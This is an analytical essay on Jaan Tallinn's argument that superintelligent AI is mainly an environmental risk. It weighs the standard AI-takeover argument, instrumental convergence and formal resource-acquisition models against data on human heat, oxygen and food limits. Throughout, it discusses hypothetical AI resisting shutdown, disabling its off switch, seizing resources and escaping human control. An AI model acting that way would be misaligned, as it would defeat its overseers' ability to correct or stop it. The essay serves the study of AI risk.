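# Advanced AI as a risk to the environment humans need

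## The argument and where it comes from

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the internet telephone service Skype, thinks the central danger from advanced artificial intelligence is to the physical environment. An AI far more capable than people might change the planet's temperature, air or land for its own purposes until humans could no longer live there. It could do this without hating anyone. This view is the environmental framing of AI risk. It concerns AI systems that do not yet exist and is separate from concerns about the electricity and water that data centres use today, though people often confuse the two.

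Tallinn started from an older argument for fearing AI and gave it a physical ending, so the older argument has to come first.

### The standard argument

The standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity has four steps. It begins by assuming that somebody will build a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science, engineering, persuasion and the design of better AI.

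The next step in the argument is that the superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what its makers or humanity want. Developers train a modern AI and check that it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals line by line. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small, weak AI may do mostly what its makers want while doing something slightly different, and that this difference can become very large once the system is more capable. Soares compares this with human evolution. A taste for sweet things served our ancestors well when sweetness meant ripe fruit, but people with food factories now satisfy the same taste in ways that make them ill.

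Whatever its final goal, the AI will also have instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any other goal. These include getting energy and raw materials, and staying in operation, since an AI can't achieve anything once someone switches it off. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example of an AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. Such an AI might conclude that the atoms in human bodies would be more useful as paper clips.

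The last step in the argument is that humans cannot stop the AI. The physicist Max Tegmark argues for this briefly in *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of essays edited by the literary agent John Brockman. (The manuscript, which a committee of the US Congress released, is online as Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025).) Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals. A superintelligence is therefore by definition much better at accomplishing its goals than we are at accomplishing ours, and he concludes that it will prevail. But being better at pursuing goals in general does not guarantee victory in a particular contest, where humans may start out with all the power stations, factories and armies. A person is far cleverer than a tiger but can still lose a fight with one in a locked cage. So the step also needs support from claims about what the AI could get hold of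 and how soon.

If all four steps hold, the AI's goals determine the future, and humans survive only if their survival happens to fit those goals. Tegmark compares the AI to people who have nothing against ants but flood anthills to build a hydroelectric dam.

Because the standard argument does not assume malice, it avoids one common objection. The psychologist Steven Pinker, another contributor to the collection, complains that tales of AI doom project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence by assuming that a clever machine must crave power, as some male primates do. This is a fair criticism of many films, but in the standard argument the AI gathers energy and resists shutdown only as a means to its goal, and would do both without any desire for power. A critic has to deny a different premise, such as the claim that capable systems will pursue any goal so single-mindedly.

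The standard argument leaves open how people would die. In Bostrom's version, an AI takes the atoms in their bodies. Another AI might release a disease or win a war. Tallinn says the planet would become uninhabitable for them.

### Tallinn and his debts

Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia, studied physics, and spent about a decade writing computer games before working on the file-sharing program Kazaa and then on Skype. He sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. Two years later, according to Popular Science, he came across an online essay by Yudkowsky, who had already written more than a thousand articles and blog posts. Tallinn wrote a program to collect them in date order and spent most of a year reading them. In March 2009 the two men talked for four hours in a chain restaurant in California. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a 2023 podcast interview with The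 Cognitive Revolution, Tallinn recalled that he had gone there to test Yudkowsky's arguments and had found no flaws in them.

By his own account, Tallinn took Yudkowsky's arguments, repackaged them in his own words, and used the reputation he had earned at Skype to give them credibility. The general case for fearing AI in his statements is therefore mostly Yudkowsky's, though the emphasis on air, temperature and soil seems to be more Tallinn's own. By 2018 he had given more than $600,000 to the institute where Yudkowsky works. He also co-founded two organisations that study threats to human survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in the United States.

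Tallinn has also invested in companies that build the technology. He was an early investor in Anthropic and in DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and sat on DeepMind's board. In a Manifold interview he named these two as the notable investments in his portfolio. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he bought into AI research companies for influence rather than profit, and tried to hold just enough to have a voice because he did not want to speed them up. The value of his Anthropic stake is unclear. When Tallinn returned to Manifold in 2026, the host, Steve Hsu, suggested about $10 billion, but Hsu had the figure from an AI model and warned that it could be totally wrong. Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected it, but said that each individual stakeholder in Anthropic now has less and less voice.

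These holdings give no obvious reason to discount his warnings, since an investor in AI has little to gain from calling the product lethal. But they fit poorly with his advice, because some of his own money helped put the leading companies in what he describes as a cutthroat race.

### From the stairway to the thermostat

The environmental theme appeared early, in a public lecture Tallinn gave in Cambridge on 1 February 2012. *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012) summarised the lecture for the university's Centre for Science and Policy. Each stair in Tallinn's model is an agent that controls the Earth's future until something it created replaces it. The first was self-replicating genetic material. Evolution acted on it and eventually produced *Homo sapiens*, the third stair. In his view, human technology is now replacing evolution as the main force shaping the future, and artificial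 general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, is just ahead. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which AI designs ever better AI, and humans would lose control of what happens next. Once that point comes, Loveless writes, "ecological catastrophe is almost inevitable".

She does not report why. The stairway is a model of who controls the future, and a new controller might do anything with the planet, including leave it alone. Most of the difficulty in the environmental framing is in showing that losing control would lead to losing a habitable Earth. She also describes AGI as machines with self-awareness, whereas Tallinn later said, in 2023, that a very advanced AI would probably not be conscious, just very competent.

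He filled part of the gap the same year, when Asher Moses interviewed him in Australia for the newspaper *The Age*. The text is also available as Estonian World's *Rise of The Machines*. Tallinn spoke of a "sudden global ecological catastrophe" and used gorillas to explain it. He said they will go extinct because humans are rearranging the environment, not because humans are conspiring against them. A planet that used to produce forests now produces cities. He therefore wanted people to make sure that a superintelligence does not take up "terraforming projects", by which he meant changing the planet's atmosphere or soil. The word ordinarily refers to making another planet fit for humans, but Tallinn feared that a superintelligence would make this one unfit for them.

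The gorilla comparison shows that one species can ruin another through a side effect, a change that an agent causes but does not aim at, merely by being more capable and having a use for the same land. But it does not establish Tallinn's conclusion. Humans and gorillas are close relatives and breathe the same air at much the same temperatures, and humans took the gorillas' forest without making the air unbreathable for them. The case is thus no evidence that a stronger party will push the atmosphere beyond what the weaker one can bear, and it could not be evidence about machines, whose needs differ from ours far more than ours differ from a gorilla's. Hunting and disease have also done some of the damage that Tallinn attributes to cities, and gorillas still survive, partly because some people protect them.

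Tallinn also raised the problem of control in the interview. Engineers normally build a first version of something and then refine it, but to refine a superintelligence they would have to turn off the first version, and he asked how anyone could turn off something smarter than themselves. He also described an outcome "even worse" than destruction. If an AI had the job of making people happy and measured its success by counting smiles, its easiest method would be to sedate everyone and fix their faces in a grin, even though the air would still be breathable. In 2012, then, a ruined environment was one of several bad outcomes Tallinn described, and not clearly the one he feared most.

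In 2015 he gave a longer account of the motive to Edge, the online forum that Brockman founded. Crediting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said the worry is that AIs will become more and more competent, rather than malevolent or angry at humans. A very competent system, he said, might steer the world towards something that people do not exactly want. He also added to his earlier point about switching off, saying that once an autonomous system can model its creators well enough to discover that it has an off switch, it has instrumental reasons to disable it. He used the gorillas again, this time as an example of creatures that live under a smarter species. He hardly mentioned climate or soil, apart from praising LA-602, the wartime American study of whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere alight. Most of what he told Edge about the risk from AI belongs to the standard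 argument.

Popular Science reported in 2018 that Tallinn told his dinner companions that no one would say a thermostat is conscious, but it is "really inconvenient" to be up against one in a room set to negative 30 degrees. The thermostat is competent at reaching one simple target. It has no feelings about anybody, and it can make the room deadly for a person who cannot reach the dial. The person can usually leave the room, but it is harder to leave a planet.

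### "Dissident Messages"

Tallinn made his fullest statement in "Dissident Messages", his essay for Brockman's collection *Possible Minds*. The manuscript at Epstein Exposed predates publication, so the printed wording may differ. The title refers to two messages that began with a few outsiders. The first was that the Soviet occupation of countries such as Estonia must end, and the second was that continued progress in AI could set off a runaway process that would probably kill everyone. Tallinn traces the second message past Yudkowsky to the founders of computing, including Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that machines would at some stage take control.

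For about a hundred thousand years, according to the essay, human brains have been the most sophisticated mechanisms on Earth for shaping the future. The essay again cites the forests that became cities as a sign of this power. It calls the period a "human-brain regime", which superhuman AI would end.

The environmental passage takes up less than a page. Tallinn complains that the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned about thinking machines in 1950, and participants in today's public debate both treat AI as a social danger, a matter of careless automated decisions, lost jobs or biased software. He finds these discussions valuable but "stunningly parochial". The central point, he writes, is that "superintelligent AI is an environmental risk".

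Tallinn borrows a fable from the novelist Douglas Adams. A puddle wakes up in a hole that fits it astonishingly well, concludes that the world must exist for its sake, and is surprised to find itself disappearing. Humans who expect the planet to go on suiting them make the same mistake, because evolution adapted them to the planet and could not adapt the planet to them. They need air with enough oxygen, at roughly room temperature and a pressure of about 100 kilopascals (close to normal at sea level). Tallinn writes that people die within minutes if these conditions are disturbed even briefly.

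Silicon-based intelligence has no such worries, which is why exploring space with probes costs much less than sending people. But a superintelligence will care greatly about efficient computation, for which the Earth's present environment is "almost certainly suboptimal". The planet might therefore pass from global warming caused by humans to "machinogenic global cooling", caused by machines. On this view, a big task for safety research is to keep an AI with a much larger footprint than ours from making the Earth uninhabitable for biological life.

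Tallinn's argument is very compressed, and he doesn't estimate how much energy or how many years a planetary change would take. He also infers too much from "almost certainly suboptimal". Even if a different planet would suit an AI better, the AI would have a reason to rebuild this one only if that took fewer resources than the alternatives, such as putting the computers somewhere cold. Tallinn mentions another alternative a few lines later, when he writes that almost all the atoms and free energy that could sustain a civilisation in the long run are in deep space. He offers this as good news for humanity, but it would be equally true for an AI.

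The essay also moves from harm as a side effect to deliberate environmental change. People who clear forests harm gorillas without aiming to get rid of them. An AI that cooled the Earth to run computers more efficiently would be changing the environment as a means to its other goals. Neither case involves hostility, but the two call for different evidence. A side effect requires only that the AI's activities be large and that it take no care to avoid harm, while planned cooling requires that the AI have a use for a colder Earth.

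Other writers have since adopted the label, including the philosopher Émile Torres, who extends the danger to the whole biosphere in Salon's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström used it for his talk *AI risk as a global environmental problem* (2023), in which he proposed that anyone who worries that a project might kill all humans and destroy the biosphere should back off, even if a neighbour may be building the same thing. Tallinn's emphasis has changed since 2019, and by 2026 he was warning mainly about self-sustaining AI, which could build, power, repair and improve itself without human help.

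### Five premises

None of Tallinn's statements sets the argument out step by step. Taken together, they rest on five premises:

1. Humans can live only within a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food supply, the habitable range.
2. Machines do not need that range.
3. A capable AI would have reason to change the conditions that keep the Earth within it.
4. The change could be large enough and fast enough to kill everyone.
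5. Nobody could prevent the change, or nobody who could prevent it would do so.

The premise about human needs is the least controversial, at least for an unprotected body. It is less simple for people with shelter, since some already live in polar stations and submarines, and a few live in orbit. The standard argument doesn't use this premise, because an engineered plague, for example, would kill people even if the environment stayed habitable.

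The standard argument needs only a similar premise to the one about machines. Its proponents have to suppose that an AI could eventually do without living humans, because otherwise killing them would be self-defeating. They need not suppose that the AI could do without a mild climate. The two suppositions are connected in practice, because as long as people staff the power stations and chip factories, the machines depend on whatever those people depend on.

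The two arguments also overlap in the premise that an AI would have reason to change the environment. Instrumental goals already give it a reason to seek energy and materials. Tallinn adds that getting or using them on the scale a superintelligence would want must alter the air, the land or the temperature. That claim could be false even if everything in the standard argument about instrumental goals is true.

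Only the environmental framing includes the premise about size and speed. This premise is also the easiest to test by calculation, because physics limits how fast anything, however intelligent, can heat or cool a planet. Speed matters as much as size, because people would have time to adapt or fight back if a change took a thousand years, but might not if it took a decade.

Both arguments have the same last premise. It covers governments, the companies that build AI, rival AI systems, and the AI itself, which might be able to keep the Earth habitable and choose to. Pinker's second complaint, in the same collection, is relevant to this premise. He writes that prophets of technological doom ignore norms and institutions or drastically underestimate their power. His examples are mostly about surveillance and censorship, where humans stay in charge of the machines and can hold one another to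 rules. They cannot settle whether rules would bind a system that humans could not switch off, which the standard argument puts in doubt. But they do count against assuming that nobody would step in earlier, while humans could still switch the system off.

The environmental argument is the more specific of the two, so extinction through a changed planet cannot be more probable than extinction through superintelligence by any means. Similarly, Tallinn was reluctant to give an explicit account of an AI escaping human control when Hsu asked for one in 2026, because almost any added detail makes a scenario less likely.

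If all five premises are true, they show that a remade environment could kill everyone, but not that it is the *main* danger. That claim requires a comparison with the other ways a superintelligence might kill everyone, and the order of events could matter a great deal to that comparison. An AI that expected people to resist the remaking of their planet would have a reason to kill them first, in which case they would already be dead when the planet grew cold.

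## What humans need from the planet and what machines need

Tallinn's argument starts from the claim that people can live only within the habitable range, while machines do not need it. Physiology and engineering support most of this. But the human limits vary a great deal with the length of exposure and people's equipment, and today's machines need conditions much closer to ours than he suggests.

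### Heat and cold

A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat and has to get rid of it. In hot weather, the body loses most of this heat as sweat evaporates. Sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air, so air temperature alone is a poor guide to danger. Wet-bulb temperature, the reading from a thermometer with a wet cloth over its bulb and air blowing past it, is a better guide. Desert air at 45 °C and 10% humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of only about 21 °C, while air at 33 °C and 80% humidity has one of about 30 °C.

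Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, used basic physics to work out the highest wet-bulb temperature a person could survive. The body's core stays near 37 °C, and the skin must be at 35 °C or below for heat to flow outwards. An object cannot lose heat to surroundings whose wet-bulb temperature is higher than its own temperature, however wet or windswept it is. Above 35 °C wet-bulb, heat therefore builds up in the body until the core reaches 42 or 43 °C, which is lethal. People can endure such conditions for a few hours at most. The 35 °C limit assumes a person who is naked, soaked, resting, out of the sun and in a strong wind, so the limit is lower in less favourable conditions.

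Such conditions are very rare today. Sherwood and Huber found no wet-bulb temperature above 31 °C in a decade of weather data, and *The existential risk space of climate change* reports that observers have since recorded values above 35 °C in only a few exceptional cases. Sherwood and Huber estimated that the world would have to warm by about 7 °C before small areas passed the limit, and by 11 or 12 °C before most of the places where people now live did. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that in later climate models the first occasional breaches occur at 3 or 4 °C of warming, around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia.

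In practice, people overheat at lower temperatures, because they can sweat only so fast, usually wear clothes and rarely have a strong wind to cool them. Researchers at Penn State found that the body can no longer hold its temperature steady above 30 to 31 °C wet-bulb in warm, humid air, or above only 25 to 28 °C in hot, dry air. Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, then checked whether this kind of test finds a true limit. They raised the humidity in steps around 12 volunteers until core temperature began to climb, which happened at about 32.3 °C wet-bulb. Later they kept the same people slightly above or below that point for up to nine hours. At about 33.7 °C, the volunteers were on course for heat stroke within ten hours. At about 30.9 °C, they were still warming, but so slowly that heat stroke would have taken more than a day.

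Many people die at wet-bulb temperatures well below 35 °C. *Reclassifying lethal heat* (Rouse, Debnath and colleagues, 2026) examined 979 heatwaves with reported deaths. None passed 35 °C, and 56.5% stayed below 25 °C. Age explains part of this. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (Vanos and colleagues, 2023) calculated survival limits between 25.8 and 34.1 °C for young adults, depending on humidity and sun, and as low as 21.9 °C for older adults.

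For public health the low figures are the important ones, but they are nearly irrelevant to extinction, because most people in a city survive a heatwave that kills some of their neighbours. To kill everyone, the heat would have to kill the fittest people in the coolest places they could reach, and their limit in humid air is probably 33 to 35 °C wet-bulb. Dry air can also be too hot to survive. In simulations of a person doing very little, *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* puts the limit at an air temperature of 50 °C, above which the body overheats within six hours at any humidity.

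Cold has no comparable limit. Clothing and insulation hold in the heat that the body makes, whereas cooling a room below the outside temperature takes a machine and a power supply. People live in some Siberian towns where winter days regularly fall below −40 °C. If machines cooled the planet, as Tallinn imagines, most people would probably die of hunger before the cold itself killed them.

### Air, water and crops

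Tallinn's claim that people die within minutes if the air changes even briefly is right only for a large and sudden change. Oxygen at sea level has a pressure of about 21 kilopascals. According to *The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* (Martin, McKenna and Livina, 2016), a person suddenly exposed to 8 kilopascals has four or five minutes of useful consciousness. Yet climbers with weeks to adjust can reach the top of Everest, where the oxygen pressure is 7 kilopascals, without bottled oxygen.

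Burtscher, Amaru and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal for defining the severity of environmental hypoxia*, put the minimum for permanent human residence at about 10.2% oxygen in air at sea-level pressure. That is roughly half the normal share and equivalent to an altitude of 5,500 metres. The highest city in the world, La Rinconada in Peru, is at 5,100 to 5,300 metres, and chronic mountain sickness is common among its residents. A population must also be able to bear healthy children. Martin and colleagues note that birth weight falls by about 100 grams for every 1,000 metres of altitude, though the drop is smaller among peoples who have lived at high altitude for many generations.

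Carbon dioxide makes up about 0.043% of outdoor air. American workplace rules allow 0.5% over an eight-hour day, and safety officials treat 4% as an immediate danger to life. The present concentration would have to double more than six times to reach 4%. Sherwood and Huber give a range of 1.9 to 4.5 °C of warming for each doubling, so even at the low end the planet would warm by some 12 °C first, and the heat would be the greater danger. Too little carbon dioxide would be just as deadly, because people depend on plants that need it. Wheat and rice stop gaining carbon at around 0.005%, though people breathing that air would notice no difference.

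A person with no fresh water to drink dies within days, but needs only two or three litres a day to stay alive. Growing that person's food takes a few thousand litres a day, most of which falls as rain. Desalination could supply drinking water for a large population fairly easily, but replacing the rain that falls on the world's fields would require an enormous expansion of desalination capacity.

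Agriculture would fail long before the planet became unfit for the human body. Rice, wheat and maize provide about half of the calories people eat, and all need several months of suitable weather in the right order. Rice sets little grain if the air is much above 35 °C for even about an hour while the plant is flowering, and frost kills maize. Each crop also needs weeks of strong sunlight to fill its grain, so farmers on a hotter Earth could not just move their fields towards the poles, where winters are dark and much of the soil is poor.

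Hunger kills more slowly than heat or suffocation. The world stores a few months' worth of grain, and people could also eat livestock, fish and whatever still grew. A change that ended outdoor farming would starve billions of people over a year or two. People who had food stores or could grow food under cover would survive, unless a second change or a failure of their shelters killed them too.

### The human fragility argument

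Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, base an argument about AI on the number of these limits. They call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would transform the human habitat at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if humans could not stop or reverse the transformation even if they all agreed to. People might still be able to redirect it.

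A prepotent AI does not have to be superintelligent. It might outdo the world's scientists and engineers at research, manipulate governments into handing over resources, or copy itself and use up the Earth's materials too fast for anyone to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare such an AI to a virus, which can destroy an animal without being smarter in any ordinary sense, because it only has to get past the animal's immune system.

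According to the human fragility argument, people need many things at once, such as oxygen, liquid water, air and water free of poisons, low radiation, suitable pressure and temperature, and food they can digest. Most possible states of the Earth lack at least one of these. A prepotent AI would change the state of the Earth in a way nobody could reverse. Unless people work to make the system safe, the new state will probably be one in which humans cannot survive.

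Prepotence and human fragility contribute to the risk in different ways. If humans were fragile but could still stop the AI, they might notice the damage in time and reverse it, as governments did when they banned the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. Hardier humans might lose all power to an unstoppable AI and still be able to breathe and eat. Machines' tolerance of harsher conditions removes another safeguard, because an AI that needed the same air as people would have to protect it for its own sake.

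The length of the list matters because humans need every condition on it. Suppose an AI had a 10% chance of ruining each of seven conditions. If the chances were independent, the probability of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. But they are unlikely to be independent, because an AI careful enough to keep the oxygen would probably keep the water too, and a careless one might ruin both. If the AI would ruin either all seven or none, the probability would be only 10%.

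A further difficulty is that an AI would start from the present Earth and change it in particular directions, whereas Critch and Krueger say that an arbitrary prepotent AI would probably leave the Earth unfit for humans, just as an arbitrary planet would be. The AI might leave the oxygen alone because it had no reason to change it. The industrial revolution was large enough to count towards prepotence, and more than eight billion people are alive today. Critch and Krueger answer that many kinds of change would cross some limit if they compounded for long enough. That is true, but it has to be shown that the changes an AI made would keep compounding. They also grant that the danger depends on which systems people build and how much care they take, and they do not try to quantify it.

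The argument also gives no reason to expect that an AI would transform the planet, because it simply defines prepotent systems as ones that do.

### What machines need

Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, as Critch and Krueger point out. Manufacturers commonly rate ordinary computer chips for surroundings of 0 to 70 °C, and military ones for −55 to 125 °C. No chip needs oxygen, which corrodes metal parts, especially in damp or salty air. In 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed container of 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, and filled it with dry nitrogen. When engineers raised it two years later, the servers had failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land. The engineers suspected that the nitrogen had helped, along with the absence of people to bump into the equipment.

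Chips need electricity, and they need cooling because they turn nearly all of that electricity into heat. Cooling is difficult in space, where there is no air or water to carry heat away and a spacecraft has to radiate it from large panels. A hot planet would also cause problems for computers, though less serious ones than for people. Machines therefore have a much greater advantage over humans in the cold, or without air, than in the heat. This fits Tallinn's guess that an AI would be more likely to cool the Earth than to warm it.

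The data centres that run today's AI are far more sensitive to heat than the chips inside them. Engineering guidelines recommend that data centres take in air at 18 to 27 °C, which is close to what office workers like. *How hot is too hot for people?* (Filingeri and Koch Esteves, 2025) puts the upper limit of comfort for a clothed person sitting quietly at 26 °C in moderately humid air. When London reached 40 °C in July 2022, cooling systems failed at data centres that Google and Oracle were using, and both companies had to shut down equipment. The processors could have tolerated air at 40 °C, but the cooling systems had been designed for milder weather.

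Chip factories have even stricter requirements. A speck of dust can ruin a circuit, so the factories constantly filter their air and rinse the chips in extremely pure water. A large plant can use tens of millions of litres of this water a day. During Taiwan's 2021 drought, the chipmaker TSMC trucked in water. The same year, a cold spell in Texas cut the power to Samsung's factory in Austin and halted production for weeks.

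These episodes show a dependence on stable weather that better engineering could reduce. A chip factory already makes its own clean air and pure water, and could in principle do so in a climate too harsh for humans if it had power and recycled its water. Its supply chain is harder to enclose because it depends on people to mine the ores, refine the chemicals, drive the trucks, and repair power lines after storms, and those people need food. Mars rovers show that machines can operate outside the habitable range, but so far people have built them only within it.

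So Tallinn's second premise is false of today's AI industry, though it is true of individual machines. An AI that wrecked the climate now would soon run out of electricity and spare parts. The premise could become true if machines took over all the human work that supplies them.

### Living in shelters

Writers on extreme climate change have thought more than writers on AI have about how far shelters weaken the first premise. In *Could climate change make Earth uninhabitable for humans?*, the former climate physicist Niel Bowerman says that habitability depends on technology as well as environment. He would call the Earth uninhabitable only if people could not survive anywhere on it, which he thinks is unlikely if economic and technical progress continues. Engineers are already working towards habitats on the Moon and Mars, and a badly overheated Earth would probably be easier to live on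 than either. He is less sure that people could survive if a collapse had left them with only Stone Age tools.

The distant past gives his view some support. About 55 million years ago the Earth was around 12 °C warmer than it is now, by Bowerman's figures, and no mass extinction followed, though the warming was much slower than today's. Mammals may have adapted partly by shrinking. Sherwood and Huber note that the larger mammal groups of that era were on average about ten times lighter than those of later, cooler periods, and suggest that small bodies shed heat more easily. Humans would have to rely on air conditioning instead. Sherwood and Huber doubt that most people could afford it, and warn that power cuts would become life-threatening.

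Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, argues that whether the Earth becomes uninhabitable and whether humans die out are different questions, and that the philosopher Toby Ord set out to answer the second but answered the first. Kemp imagines a world 4 °C warmer in which a nuclear war disables a system for dimming sunlight. Temperatures then rise sharply, an altered smallpox virus escapes from a laboratory, and the last human dies, scarred and malnourished, near Dunedin in New Zealand. Dunedin is still habitable in this scenario, but too few people are left, with too little of their old industry, to survive.

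Kemp's point makes extinction easier to reach than Bowerman's test implies, but it doesn't support Tallinn's argument much, since the environment is only one of several causes in the story. Bowerman's reassurance applies poorly to AI because it assumes that people keep their factories and power stations while they adapt, and that the climate eventually settles. A prepotent AI might take the factories and keep changing the climate.

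No community has yet lived for decades in a sealed habitat that provided all its own food, air and spare parts. In 1991 eight people shut themselves into Biosphere 2, a complex of glasshouses in Arizona, to live for two years on what grew inside. Soil microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and the oxygen level fell from 21% to about 14% before the managers pumped more in. Space stations and Antarctic bases rely on deliveries.

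Such shelters could save few people because growing food indoors takes so much energy. An adult needs about 100 watts of food energy. If lamps and crops together turned 1% of the electricity supplied into food energy, a fair guess for efficient indoor farming, each person would need a continuous 10 kilowatts. Feeding eight billion people this way would take about 80 million megawatts, more than twenty times the world's present electricity supply. Feeding 5,000 would take 50 megawatts, which a small power station could deliver.

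If only those 5,000 survived, more than 99.9999% of people would be dead, but humanity would not be extinct, and the premise that the change could kill everyone would strictly be false. Many writers would still count this as an existential catastrophe, because the term, as Bowerman defines it, also covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Kemp dislikes such definitions because people disagree about what our potential is. For an argument about extinction, though, the difference between 5,000 survivors and none is important, and which one happens depends on whether the shelters last.

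A few thousand people might be enough to avoid serious inbreeding if they could meet and marry across shelters, but they would be far too few to run a modern industry. They would eventually need new pumps, filters and antibiotics, and once their stores ran out, they could get these only from whoever still had factories. If the AI had the factories, the survivors would live only as long as it supplied them or they could take what they needed without being stopped.

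## Why an AI with no ill will would change the environment

An AI with its own factories could survive without people, but it would still need a reason to alter the planet they live on. Tallinn's third premise is that it would have one. The AI might use part of the environment as a resource, such as by covering farmland with solar panels. It might change the environment to suit its machines, as in Tallinn's machine-made cooling. Or it might do damage as a side effect, as a factory might poison a river it doesn't use. Anyone who predicts such a side effect has to explain why the AI would not take the trouble to avoid it.

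### Resources as a means to almost any goal

The argument that an AI would seek resources whatever its goal goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will resist being switched off, and it will try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. Its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts.

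Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the idea more cautiously. He avoids the word "drive" because an agent can pursue something without feeling an urge to, as people do when they file tax returns. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include resources, survival, stable goals, better thinking and better technology. Even an AI with a modest goal may have a reason to acquire more resources. If its goal were to make 32 paper clips, it could make them and then keep using resources to check that there really were 32, as long as it could do so without sacrificing anything it valued.

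Bostrom also limits the thesis. He says resources may not be worth the trouble to an agent that has no easy way to get them, or whose rivals got them first. And he says we can predict that an agent will pursue these instrumental goals, but not which actions it will take. So Tallinn can use the thesis to argue that an AI would seek energy and matter, but it doesn't show that the AI would change the air.

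*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model in which the universe is divided into regions. At each step, an agent spends resources on actions in these regions, and some actions yield new resources. The agent's total score is the sum of the regions' scores, and the agent is indifferent to a region if its score is the same whatever happens there.

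Now suppose that people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent. Suppose also that the agent can extract at least as many resources there as it uses in extracting them, and that these resources would let it score higher elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then includes taking resources from the human region, because leaving the region alone gains the agent nothing and lowers its score elsewhere. An agent that does care about the region may still take the resources if it would gain more elsewhere than it could lose there.

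An AI that can mine asteroids can also strip farmland, which weakens the objection that it would go to space for its energy and matter. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore say that anyone who expects an AI to leave the Earth's biosphere alone has to show that it would lose more than it gained by stripping it. By their estimate, a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. Burning everything that grows on a piece of land would thus yield only as much energy as ten days of sunlight on it. An AI looking for energy would get much more from solar panels on the land than from burning the plants, so it would clear the plants to make room for the panels.

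In the model, the agent trades only as long as trade brings it more than taking would. This also limits the argument, made by some writers, that a clever AI will cooperate because trade, too, is useful for almost any goal.

The model makes extraction look easier than it might be. It assumes that the agent has no better use for the resources it extracts with, but robots that are clearing farmland cannot build spacecraft at the same time, and while robots are scarce, they might be more useful elsewhere. It also assumes that the agent finds the best possible plan, however hard that is to work out. In another respect, the model understates the risk to people, because its regions affect each other only through the agent's stock of resources. On Earth, smoke and heat cross borders, so an AI could leave the human region untouched and still ruin it through what it does in neighboring regions.

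### How many goals does this cover?

Omohundro and Bostrom mostly argue from examples, but there are counterexamples. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources would delay the delivery. Gallow also points out that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

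To get beyond examples, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about Sia's desires and gives every way the world could turn out a random score. The scores are independent of one another, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected score. Gallow proves that she is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, so if she has to choose between clearing the farmland and leaving it alone, she is as likely to do one as the other.

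Gallow does find some biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, and in many decisions she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. She also tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later, which is the closest his results come to a preference for resources. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. This is not a bias towards staying alive, because it would also lead her to play Russian roulette if each round she survived brought another decision. When a reader of his draft described a decision that involved seeking power, Gallow replied that Sia would lean towards such plans because there are more of them, and away from them because they are less predictable. He had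 no idea which effect would be stronger.

Gallow's result depends heavily on the assumption that the scores are independent. The scores for a goal such as making paper clips are not, because a world with a million paper clips scores higher than a world with a thousand, whatever else differs between them. Goals like this, to get as much of something as possible, are a vanishingly small share of Gallow's random draws. They are probably much more common among the goals companies would pay for, such as more computing, research or revenue, and an AI with one of those goals would usually have a use for more electricity.

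The proof is therefore a good reason to doubt that almost any possible goal would make an AI gather resources, but it has little bearing on the goals that developers are likely to give their systems. Gallow mentions that an AI trained for a task might be more likely to want to do that task, but he sets the point aside because Bostrom's argument treats the goals as unpredictable. Training might also teach an AI to respect limits, such as a budget or the law. Gallow is right that nobody can find out by reasoning alone which desires future systems will have.

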